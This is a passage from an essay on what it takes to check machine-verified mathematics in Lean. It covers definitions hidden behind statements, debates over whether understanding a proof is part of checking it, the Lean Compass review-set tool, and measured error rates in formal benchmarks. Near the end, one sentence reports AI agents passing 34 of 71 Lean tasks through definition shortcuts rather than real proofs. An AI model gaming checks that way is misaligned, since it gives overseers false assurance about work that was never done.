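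The best evidence for this reply came from the same research group a month after the Hamilton paper. In *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*, Qin, Liao and colleagues (2026) formalized a much harder result in the same repository. The Poincaré conjecture is that every closed three-manifold in which any loop can shrink to a point has the shape of a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s by extending Hamilton's method. Mathlib already contained the definitions needed to state the conjecture, and the statement itself, marked as needing a proof. Qin and colleagues confirmed in Lean that their theorem proves Mathlib's statement with no added hypotheses.

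That statement does not mention curvature, so a reader can ignore the project's definition of it, just as a reader of the Fermat proof can ignore the definition of modularity. This makes the theorem easier to check than the other one, even though it is harder to prove. The paper still says that interpreting the theorem "requires review of the definitions and hypotheses".

Many projects fall between these two. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) uses Mathlib's zeta function but defines its own functions for counting zeros up to a given height. Four files that import only Mathlib contain its definitions and six statements, without the proofs, so a reviewer can see exactly what the project has added. The statements have no hypotheses. Some of the proofs rely on computer searches, and the project assumes the result of each search as an axiom, which an axiom report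 will show.

Even a well-tested Mathlib definition can mislead readers who don't know it. *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025) lists as a pitfall the distance in `Fin n → ℝ`, a common way to write lists of n real numbers in Lean. Mathlib defines this distance as the largest difference between coordinates, so the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1 rather than √2. A newcomer who assumes the usual distance will misread a theorem that uses Mathlib's definition.

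New research also tends to need definitions that Mathlib lacks. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) wrote that he could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them, and that the libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude. He said he would gladly use an AI system that produced ten formally verified papers a year, provided he had learned to read formal statements well enough to confirm that they meant what he wanted. Until the libraries grow enough, many of those papers would introduce definitions that no other project had used. Chow and colleagues plan to make the stable parts of their project general enough for others to reuse, which would give its definitions more of the testing that Mathlib's have had.

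## The view that checking includes understanding

People who read a theorem's final statement, with or without the definitions behind it, want to know whether the theorem is true. Referees and readers have traditionally also wanted to see why a result holds, judge whether it matters, place it among known results and find steps they can reuse. Mathematicians who count this work as part of checking conclude that machine checking replaces only some of what people do.

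### Two proofs of the same fact

A small example shows how certifying a result differs from understanding it. For any whole number n, n³ − n is a multiple of 6. For instance, 4³ − 4 = 60.

One way to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every integer n is to check six cases, because the result depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 6. The remainders 0 to 5 give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6.

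Another proof rewrites n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). Any three consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, so their product is a multiple of 6.

Lean's kernel would accept either proof, and the theorem would be equally certain. But the factorization shows where the 6 comes from and suggests further results. For example, the product of four consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 24, because the four numbers include a multiple of 4, another even number and a multiple of 3. Someone who had seen only the six cases would have no reason to expect this.

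### What authors and referees argue about

Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, gives two examples from his own career as an applied mathematician. When he and a co-author submitted a paper that appeared in 2018, much of the discussion was about whether to split it into a theory paper and an application paper. They wanted to keep the two together, partly because the application showed why the theory deserved publication. The main argument over another paper was whether to present the reasoning in the language of probability or of differential equations. Nobody questioned the correctness of the proofs in either case.

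Two papers by one author can't show what referees usually do, but Lehalle's explanation is plausible. Nobody has to persuade mathematicians that a famous open problem matters. In most papers, though, the authors chose the problem themselves and have to defend the choice.

Lehalle also wants authors to point out the weak and strong links in their reasoning. A weak link is a step that keeps the result from being stronger, and pointing it out shows other people where to direct their efforts. A strong link is a step that other people could use in other problems. He thinks AI-generated Lean code conveys none of this because it mixes the main line of reasoning with the supporting detail, though he allows that software may one day separate them.

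Judging whether a piece of mathematics matters can take decades. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, describes a lecture by Bernhard Riemann, published in 1868, that introduced the general notion of a manifold. Felix Klein, then a young mathematician, found much of it "dark and difficult to understand". Riemann's ideas later became central to Einstein's general relativity. Mathematicians didn't have a fully rigorous account of manifolds until the twentieth century, so they were learning from these ideas long before anyone could have formalized them.

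Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, worries that solving problems no longer brings understanding when AI systems do the work. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study similarly warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding mathematics.

### Terence Tao's warnings

The most prominent advocate of this view is Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. He uses proof assistants himself, and has led a project to formalize one of his own results in Lean.

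His earlier warnings were about wrong proofs that look right. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, he explained that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, so readers could often recognize a bad proof by its style. AI systems write bad proofs in good style, which he said "has broken that signal". He thought requiring AI systems to write proofs in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of this problem.

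He has since paid more attention to correct proofs that nobody understands. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and adds a condition each time the goal proves inadequate:

1. Solve the problem. On its own, this goal encourages wrong solutions, such as the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis that mathematicians receive by email.
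2. Verify the solution. Lean can help here, but the result may be a verified proof that nobody can explain, including the people who prompted the AI system.
3. Communicate it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it, which means using it in their own work.
5. Incorporate it into the definitive theory of the field, so that students learn it in its best form from textbooks.

Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and the least suited to AI tools. He expects a backlog at every stage after the first. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some of the submitters have said they aren't qualified to do so.

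Better writing by AI systems may not be enough. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao calls this "natural friction", and it shows readers where to slow down. An AI system can remove it, so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medalist, emphasizes the moves by which someone discovered a proof, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics. Human authors often leave these moves out too.

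Tao took the argument further in a lecture at Caltech on October 9, 2026. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), his slides for the lecture, describes a long era of "proof scarcity", when solving an open problem was rare and often took great expertise. Mathematicians could then use problem solving as a proxy for their longer-term goals. He argues that AI systems have brought an era of "proof abundance", in which the proxy no longer works. According to The Indian Express, he told the audience that blindly pursuing solutions alone had become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and an AI system that goes straight to the answer may cut that exploration short.

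This argument is about what mathematicians should value, and it gives no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has accepted. The same slides note that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof and that computers can check one.

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a group of mathematicians and other scholars, makes recommendations in response to similar concerns. In its account of mathematical values, proof provides both certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. The declaration grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025 and was published on June 2. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

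The signatories ask individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they used, provide formal proofs where feasible and take full responsibility for the correctness of what they publish. They ask professional organizations to hold automated results to standards that address the risks of automation. The standards might include human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, and outside review before submission. The signatories also want results to appear in peer-reviewed publications, because press releases and blog posts "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny". Many of the 23 recommendations concern other matters, such as copyright, funding and military uses of AI.

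The declaration therefore treats formal verification and human explanation as complementary safeguards, but it does not go as far as calling a verified proof unfinished when it lacks an explanation. Its signatories also share the concern about definitions. They warn that mistakes can enter when people or machines translate between code and ordinary mathematical concepts.

### Proof as a social process

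The idea that a proof needs readers is much older than Lean. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process rather than by following formal derivations. An author explains a proof to colleagues, and referees read it. If the result is interesting enough, others restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. This process tends to expose errors, and confidence grows in the theorems that survive it.

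They were arguing against program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that software does what it should. Such proofs are long and tedious, and the three expected that nobody would want to read, discuss or build on them. Without that social process, they argued, people could not have the confidence in these proofs that mathematicians have in ordinary theorems.

Machine checking weakens this conclusion, because confidence in a proof can come from scrutiny of the small program that checked it rather than from people who have read the proof. Sometimes readers cannot fully verify a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express recounts that referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and could not certify the whole proof. Hales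 then turned to formalization, which took about 20 years of human work and around 500,000 lines of code.

The social process continues for things the kernel can't check, such as Mathlib's definitions, which people test by using them. Mathematicians who restated and generalized a theorem also learned what it meant and what else it could be used for, and a kernel doesn't produce that knowledge when it finds errors.

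### Correctness first, understanding later

Many people who value understanding see no reason to wait for it before declaring a theorem correct. Lehalle quotes a 2018 lecture by the mathematician André Joyal, who looked forward to authors submitting papers with machine-checked proofs. A referee would then only have to decide whether the result was interesting, which Joyal thought was in some sense a better job. Kevin Buzzard, who checked Anthropic's Fermat proof, told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. "Nobody understands the whole thing," he said. "And that's fine." But such a paper has at least one person who understands each part, while a proof written by AI agents may have nobody who understands any of it.

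Some researchers already machine-check a proof before explaining it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post written the next day, observed that researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, held back one of his results because its Lean verification hadn't finished.

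Work on fifth-degree equations is a partial precedent, because the answer came before the deeper explanation. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve every fifth-degree equation. Évariste Galois then developed a theory that explains which equations such formulas can solve. The essay *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework became fundamental throughout mathematics. The precedent is only partial because people could read Abel's proof from the start.

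Tao accepts parts of this reply. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he has suggested that machines could build libraries of rough proofs for people to refine later. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that he also thinks a loss of understanding is less dangerous in pure mathematics, where software can check the proofs, than in power grids or drug development.

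He is unsure whether the later work will get done. The Stanford Daily's *Like space aliens landing* reports that he called this work "proof digestion" at a Stanford symposium. It involves streamlining proofs, explaining them and connecting them to earlier results. Mathematicians get more prestige for proving a theorem first than for digesting someone else's proof, and he wants to change that. He may already have a backlog of his own. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports in *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* that he said about a dozen problems in his own field had been solved and he hadn't had time to read all the proofs.

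### When each side would call a check finished

Both sides think explanations are worth having, but they disagree about whether explaining a proof is part of checking it or separate work that can be done afterwards.

People who treat understanding as separate work consider a check finished when the kernel has accepted the proof, the axiom report is clean, and someone competent has confirmed that the statement means what it should. In their view, other mathematicians can then rely on the theorem even if nobody can say why it is true.

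Tao is stricter and would not publish a result unless its authors showed that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credited earlier work. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, and he applies this to formally verified proofs too. The Riemann proof is unfinished by that standard because it came without a written exposition. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules also require more than a certificate. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, goes further. She asked The Indian Express whether a theorem proved "in the woods" counts as proven at all if nobody can understand it.

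Much of this dispute is about when a result deserves publication and credit. Tao's list puts verification before communication, and he calls an unexplained proof incomplete rather than doubtful. But understanding a proof can also reveal that its statement is wrong. The file that appears to prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, counts 1 as a prime. Anyone explaining that proof to an audience would probably have to use 1 as a prime, and a listener would object. If a theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other, an honest explanation of the proof would amount to pointing out the contradiction.

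A talk would add little assurance of this kind for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement is short and experts had already vetted it. It could add much more for a theorem like Hamilton's, which depends on many new definitions. But the explanation has to follow the proof that Lean checked. The Indian Express reports a claim, made in a preprint on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, that the formal proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. If so, a mathematician could fully understand the paper and still not know why the Lean proof works.

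## How much text stands behind a statement

People who want to read only the final statement and people who want an expert to read the definitions disagree partly about how much text there is to check. If a theorem relies on five definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain, someone can probably read them all in an afternoon, but if it relies on five hundred, most of what needs checking is outside the short final statement.

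Yanahama and Sannai wrote Lean Atlas, a program that counts the declarations behind a theorem's statement. A declaration is a named definition, theorem or axiom. The program maps a Lean project as a network, with declarations as points and a link wherever one declaration mentions another. One part of it, Lean Compass, finds a theorem's review set, meaning the declarations whose meaning can affect the theorem's meaning. Someone must read all of these before anyone can be sure what the theorem means.

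### Following the links that carry meaning

Every declaration in Lean has a type, and most have a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type gives only the kind of thing it defines, such as a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Its value, or body, gives the actual rule. If one declaration appears in another's type, Yanahama and Sannai call the link a type dependency. If it appears only in the other's value, they call the link a value dependency.

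Compass ignores value dependencies that start from a theorem. These lead to lemmas and constructions that appear in the proof but not in the statement. The kernel has already confirmed that the proof establishes the statement, and a different proof wouldn't change what the statement means. Readers of the Fermat formalization can therefore ignore its definition of modularity.

Value dependencies that start from a definition have to stay, because a definition's type constrains its value so little. The function that doubles a number and the function that always returns 0 have the same type, and the kernel accepts both. A reader can tell them apart only by reading their bodies and whatever those bodies refer to.

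Compass then searches the network:

1. Put the chosen theorem on a list of declarations to visit.
2. Take a declaration from the list and add it to the review set.
3. If it is a theorem, follow only the links from its statement. If it is a definition, follow the links from its type and its body.
4. Put any new declarations on the list, and return to step 2 until the list is empty.
5. Add every axiom that the project declares, even if the search didn't reach it.

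A statement can mention a theorem, for example when it uses a form of division that requires a proof that the denominator isn't zero. Compass keeps such a theorem in the review set but doesn't follow the links inside its proof.

### A reduction by hand

The triangular numbers are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, the running totals of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. If you multiply a triangular number by 8 and add 1, you always get a perfect square. For example, 8 × 6 + 1 = 49. Here is a small Lean project that states this, with dots in place of the proofs:

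```
def tri : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => tri n + (n + 1)

def IsTriangular (m : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ n, m = tri n

def oddRoot (n : ℕ) : ℕ := 2 * n + 1

theorem two_mul_tri (n : ℕ) : 2 * tri n = n * (n + 1) := ...

theorem oddRoot_sq (n : ℕ) : oddRoot n * oddRoot n = 8 * tri n + 1 := ...

theorem triangular_square (m : ℕ) (h : IsTriangular m) :
    IsSquare (8 * m + 1) := ...
```

Suppose the proof of `triangular_square` uses `oddRoot_sq`, and the proof of `oddRoot_sq` uses `two_mul_tri`. If we follow every link from `triangular_square`, we reach all six declarations.

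Compass would follow fewer dependencies. The statement of `triangular_square` uses `IsTriangular` and `IsSquare`. `IsTriangular` goes into the review set, but `IsSquare` does not, because it belongs to Mathlib, which Compass treats as trusted. The body of `IsTriangular` uses `tri`, so `tri` goes in too. The body of `tri` uses only `tri` itself and ordinary arithmetic, so the search stops there. The review set consists of the theorem, `IsTriangular` and `tri`.

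Changing the declarations shows that this is the right set. If `oddRoot` were defined as 2n + 3, the lemma about it would be false and this proof would fail, but the meaning of the main theorem would not change. If `tri` returned 0 for every n, then 0 would be the only triangular number. The theorem would mean only that 8 × 0 + 1 is a perfect square, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it. A search that skipped the bodies of definitions would miss this dependence, because `tri` appears in the body of `IsTriangular` but not in its type.

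A reviewer might still want to read `two_mul_tri`, one of the lemmas that Compass leaves out. It is the familiar formula for adding up the first n numbers, and nobody could prove it if `tri` always returned 0. Reading it may build confidence in `tri` faster than working through the recursive definition.

Mathematicians use evidence of this kind. In *Taking the Stacks Project formalisation forward*, Buzzard (2018) described formalizing the definition of a scheme, the basic kind of space in modern algebraic geometry. He then proved that affine schemes, the simplest examples, satisfied it, which gave him "some sort of hope" that the definition was right. One of his students later rewrote the definition from scratch. A review set lists the declarations that have to be right, but people may need to read more than those declarations to convince themselves that they are.

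### What the soundness claim covers

Yanahama and Sannai claim that if every declaration in the review set, Mathlib and Lean's standard library is semantically correct, then each chosen theorem means what its author intended. Part of this is true by definition, because the chosen theorem is itself in the review set. The claim is useful because it means no declaration outside the set and the trusted libraries can change the theorem's meaning. They support the claim with a proof sketch based on the reasoning above.

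The condition leaves people to make the hard judgment of whether the definitions are correct. For the file that appears to prove Goldbach's conjecture, Compass would list the project's definition of `Prime` but would not point out that the definition counts 1 as a prime.

The claim also doesn't cover the lemmas that Compass leaves out. Someone who wants to cite one has to choose it as a target and run the search again. The review set for several theorems is the union of their separate review sets.

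Misleading notation, such as a version of aⁿ that always means 1, is harder to catch. Compass works from declarations after Lean has expanded them, so nothing in the review set would point to the notation. A reviewer who suspects such a trick should read the expanded statement as well as the source file.

### Results from six projects

Yanahama and Sannai ran Compass on 38 theorems from six projects. For each theorem, they counted the project's declarations that it depends on in any way, and then how many of them remained after the search. The table gives one theorem from each project and the average reduction across the theorems they chose.

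| Project | Subject | Example, before and after | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | How common primes are | 309 → 1 | 99% |
| Carleson | Fourier series | 1,963 → 5 | 96.2% |
| Brownian Motion | A model of random movement | 227 → 14 | 94.4% |
| PhysLib | Theoretical physics | 196 → 94 | 69.0% |
| FLT | Buzzard's Fermat project | 23 → 16 | 59.8% |
| XMSS | Digital signatures | 9 → 8 | 27.3% |

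The Carleson example is the classical theorem that the project set out to prove. Almost all of its 1,963 declarations are there for the proof, and a reader who trusts Mathlib needs to look at only five, including the theorem itself. A 1 in the table means that the reader needs to look at only the theorem's own statement.

The reduction is larger for theorems that rest mostly on other theorems than for those that rest mostly on definitions. XMSS is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and its theorems are about constructions that the project defines step by step, so Compass has to keep those steps. The same project can contain both kinds of theorem. In PhysLib, one result about the symmetries of space and time went from 337 declarations to 11, while Wick's theorem, a standard tool for calculations in quantum field theory, kept nearly half of its 196.

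The percentages make the XMSS results look worse than they are, because they measure how much proof material Compass removed, while a reviewer cares about how much is left. The XMSS lemma that went from 9 declarations to 8 leaves less to read than the Brownian motion theorem that went from 227 to 14. Two intermediate results in the Carleson project lost about 90% of their declarations and still had 105 left. Of the 38 theorems, 32 had review sets of 25 declarations or fewer. This supports the expectation that review will stay small, although reviewers would have to read a little more than the final statement.

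The people who developed Compass also wrote the XMSS project, the only one of the six that consists mainly of definitions. Compass did worst on it, so they don't seem to have included it to make the tool look good. But the evidence about definition-heavy projects comes from this one small project, whose developers knew how Compass would handle it.

### What the count leaves out

Compass doesn't count anything in Mathlib, and a single word in a statement can depend on a great deal of it. In *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future*, Hartnett describes how Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin used Lean to define perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze had introduced within the previous decade. They had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions, with 30,000 connections between them.

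If Mathlib contained that definition, a theorem about perfectoid spaces could have a review set of one. A reader would rely on thousands of definitions that other people had checked, and Compass would show none of them. This is reasonable if those definitions have had years of use. The perfectoid definition had very little use at first, because Lean lacked most of the mathematics needed to do anything with it. Buzzard called the project a "gimmick", meant to show that Lean could handle modern research.

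The number of declarations is also a poor measure of reading time, as Yanahama and Sannai acknowledge. `IsTriangular` takes a few seconds to read, while the definition of a curvature tensor could take a day.

Even a short definition can be hard to judge. In *Formalization of QFT?*, a post on his blog, the mathematician Peter Woit discusses a Lean proof about quantum field theory, the framework physicists use to describe particles and forces. It proves that the simplest example, a field whose particles don't interact, satisfies five axioms from a book by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe. Anyone who knows the notation can read the axioms quickly, but physicists and mathematicians have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. Woit points out that Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader, whose initials label the axioms, originally proposed different ones. He also objects that the book's version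 doesn't fit the theories that matter most in fundamental physics. An expert could therefore dispute what the theorem shows even if the Lean code matched the book perfectly.

How much this matters depends on whether people are checking one theorem stated in existing vocabulary, one theorem with new definitions, or a whole library.

### One theorem in existing vocabulary

When Mathlib already defines every term in a theorem, the review set is just the statement. This is true of six of the eight theorems from the prime number project, and of the Fermat formalization once it is tied to Mathlib's statement. In these cases, reading only the final statement is enough for anyone who trusts Mathlib.

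These cases should become more common as Mathlib grows, though people disagree about how soon. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, estimates in his slides *Lean* that Mathlib lacks fewer than 1,000 of the definitions needed to cover modern research mathematics. Kontorovich thought the libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude. The two estimates may be closer than they seem, because one new definition can require thousands of lines of supporting theorems before anyone can use it. If de Moura is right, expert reviewers could check the missing definitions one by one, and checking most new theorems would then require little more than reading their statements.

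### One theorem with new definitions

A theorem like Hamilton's has a longer review set because its formalization had to define curvature first. The Compass results suggest that the set will usually be much smaller than the project, often a few dozen declarations. But few people will have read or used those declarations before.

Compass helps most in this situation. Without it, a reviewer of the Brownian motion theorem would have to work out which 14 of 227 declarations mattered. The theorem states that the random process the project constructs is Brownian motion, so the reviewer has to check both the construction and the definition it is supposed to meet. Lean Atlas also lets people record by hand how confident they are in each declaration, so a team can divide the work and keep track of it.

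Small review sets add up when AI systems produce theorems in bulk. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and around 45% of them, or about 325, came with some Lean code. If each of these required a reviewer to read 20 new declarations, there would be about 6,500 to read, spread across many fields with different experts. According to the post, AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before a reader can learn much from it, and nobody has yet run them systematically on these papers.

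### A whole library

The Stacks Project is an open-source reference work on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia University, started it in 2005. On November 4, 2026, the startup Axiom Math released a Lean version of the entire work. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents turned roughly 7,654 pages of text into about 16 million lines of code. That is around 2,000 lines per page.

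A library has no single final theorem. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* says that researchers and AI agents can import any of the library's definitions and theorems into new proofs. The meaning of each one therefore matters. If someone gave Compass every theorem in the library as a target, it would not exclude any of them from review, because each target belongs to its own review set. Readers could still skip the proofs, which probably make up most of the code, but they would have to read the statements and definitions.

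Axiom Math says on its website which part of its library still needs human review. `StacksCore` contains code that a person has compared with the Stacks Project and brought up to Mathlib's standards. `StacksFrontier` contains code that AI agents wrote and that has not yet had this review. Lean has checked every proof in both parts. The company invites volunteers to review code in `StacksFrontier` and move it into `StacksCore`, and it hopes Mathlib will eventually take in as much of the library as is reasonable.

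The website makes the comparison easier than it would be for most AI-generated code. Every definition and theorem in the original text has a permanent four-character tag, and the Lean versions carry the same tags, so a reviewer can find the passage that a declaration is supposed to express. The site also maps which results cite one another in the text and which depend on one another in Lean. A reviewer can check the places where the two maps differ, though a difference could just mean that the agents found another proof.

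For new contributions, Axiom wants the statement settled before anyone writes the proof. A volunteer has to submit the exact mathematical statement, the Lean statement they intend to prove, the existing declarations they will use and an outline of the proof. A maintainer then reviews this plan.

Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that definitions in such a library should "not fight with each other". Building everything as one library helps, because the agents would have had trouble applying a theorem from one chapter in another if the two chapters used incompatible notions of a scheme. But definitions can fit together and still be slightly wrong. A library could consistently treat 1 as a prime, for instance, if every theorem that needed to exclude 1 did so separately. Only comparing the definitions with the text, or with what algebraic geometers mean by the words, would reveal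 such errors.

The text isn't a perfect standard either. Columbia News reports that when de Jong typed what he had thought was the last equation, he realized he still had mistakes to fix and definitions to align. If a reviewer finds that the Lean version disagrees with the book, the error may be in the book.

Mathlib's contributors have worked much more slowly. When sparkwenc (2024) asked in *EGA/SGA/stacks project?* whether anyone was importing the whole Stacks Project into Lean, Buzzard replied that the material was going in "slowly but surely" and in no particular order. That pace gave people time to use each definition before others built on it. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* puts the 13-million-line Fermat proof at over five times the size of Mathlib. By that estimate, Axiom's library is more than six times the size of Mathlib,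 which reviewers have spent years checking.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), some of the most experienced Lean users, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible, and think a badly managed effort would probably do lasting damage. Their post predates Axiom's release and isn't a judgment on it. But a wrong definition in a popular library affects everything that imports it, rather than a few theorems in a single project, and correcting it later may break proofs that depended on the mistake.

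### What timed reviews could settle

The review set for one theorem usually contains few declarations, but that count doesn't measure how long people take to read them or how many mistakes they miss. Yanahama and Sannai list experiments with mathematicians as future work.

Researchers could take formal theorem statements that experts have vetted and plant mistakes in some of them, such as letting 1 count as a prime, removing the word "nonzero" from a definition, or adding a hypothesis that nothing satisfies. One group of reviewers would see only the final statement. Another would also get the review set from Compass, and a third would get the whole project without any guidance. The researchers would record how long each reviewer worked, how many planted mistakes the reviewer found, and how often the reviewer objected to a correct definition.

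If reviewers who saw only the statement caught nearly all the mistakes, there would be little reason to ask for more. If they missed most of the mistakes in definitions while the group with the review set found them, people who want expert review would have a strong case, and the recorded hours would show how long that review takes. Another group could hear an explanation of the proof before reviewing the statement, to test whether understanding a proof helps people notice that its theorem is wrong. The theorems should vary in proof length and number of new definitions, since the dispute is about which of these determines how much work the review takes.

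For libraries, the most useful number would be the time it takes to compare a page of text with its Lean version. At one hour per page, one person working full time could check the Stacks Project in just under four years, and a team of 60, the number of reviewers Mathlib has, could do it in a little over three weeks. At ten hours per page, that team would need more than seven months.

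## How often accepted statements say the wrong thing

Careful review is worth the effort only if formal statements are wrong reasonably often. No one seems to have measured the error rate for published formal theorems. Instead, researchers have counted mistakes in AI translations of exercises and in a collection of open problems, and outsiders have examined a few well-known results. The figures range from about 4% to 77%, mostly because they measure different things.

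### AI translations of exercises

Gusev and Bernal Neira write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that mismatches between formal statements and intended claims "are not rare". As their first piece of evidence, they report that for a 2025 benchmark, automated filters rejected most of the translations Lean had accepted and experts then removed more, but the paper doesn't give the numbers.

The numbers come from *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,560 Lean statements built from olympiad and undergraduate problems. AI models produced many candidate translations of the problems into Lean, and Lean discarded those that weren't well formed. Other models then translated the rest back into English and compared them with the original problems, and a single vote against a translation was enough to reject it. Next, an AI prover tried to prove the negation of each remaining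 statement. In one case, it refuted the claim that a certain set was {6, 9, 15} by testing the number 7. Finally, 12 people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists compared the surviving statements with the problems.

| Check | Share of translations left |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the code | 92.4% |
| Every AI reviewer approves the meaning | 32.7% |
| The AI prover fails to refute it | 30.1% |
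| Human experts approve the meaning | 21.7% |

The AI reviewers rejected about 65% of the translations that Lean had accepted. A translation passed only if every reviewer approved it, so some of the rejected ones may have been correct. They approved translations for about 30% of the high-school competition problems but only 4.63% of the problems from HardMath, a more advanced source. The HardMath rate may be lower only because the models were worse at judging harder mathematics.

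The experts' verdicts are more informative. They rejected 28% of the statements that had passed every earlier check. Unanimous approval from several AI models may be weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

If the experts were right, these figures imply that between 12% and 77% of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong. The rate would be 12% if all the translations that the AI reviewers rejected were correct, because the only errors would then be the ones that the prover and the experts removed. It would be 77% if all the translations that the AI reviewers rejected were wrong. The translators and reviewers included GPT-4, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do better.

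### Errors that remained in the benchmarks

The experts missed some mistakes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five benchmarks, including FormalMATH, with about 10,000 problems in total. Its programs search for risky patterns, such as a division with no guarantee that the denominator is nonzero. For each one, the program tries to prove the expression safe and issues a warning if it can't.

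The programs produced 4,833 findings. Lean confirmed a fault for 398 of them, such as a statement with a counterexample or hypotheses that nothing satisfies. That is about 4% of the problems, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against treating their counts as error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions of a benchmark and a program can't detect when a sensible-looking statement is about the wrong thing. In FormalMATH, they found several statements whose meaning had changed because subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero.

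One faulty statement came from a benchmark called ProverBench. The problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. If u stands for y − 2x, the solutions satisfy

u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

for a suitable n. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 give u = 2, and the formula holds with n = 1. The original problem had swapped u and x, so the statement was wrong before anyone translated it. The Lean version then added a mistake of its own by letting u be any integer instead of y − 2x. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the equation holds and the Lean statement claims that 0 = 1.

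A problem in another benchmark, CombiBench, involved the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period. Zero is smaller, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so nothing could meet the requirement. Trying zero would have exposed either mistake.

Auditors can also be too strict. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an exercise from a linear algebra textbook by Axler as an example of a missing hypothesis. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space, the exercise asks for a subspace that T maps onto the whole range of T and that contains no nonzero vector that T sends to zero. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The audit describes this hypothesis as necessary, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice guarantees that every subspace has a complement. A proof of the Lean version would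 therefore also prove the exercise. Error rates depend on whether reviewers count harmless differences like this one.

The rate can be far higher when AI agents write the definitions themselves while trying to complete a task. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 experiment in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

### Statements that experts wrote or reviewed

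Expert statements should be better than unreviewed translations. The best record of mistakes in expert statements comes from Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of open and solved problems stated in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the collection, contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations. That is about one for every 26 of the collection's 7,559 statements, or about one for every 16 if we count only the 4,565 research problems and not the tests and other supporting material.

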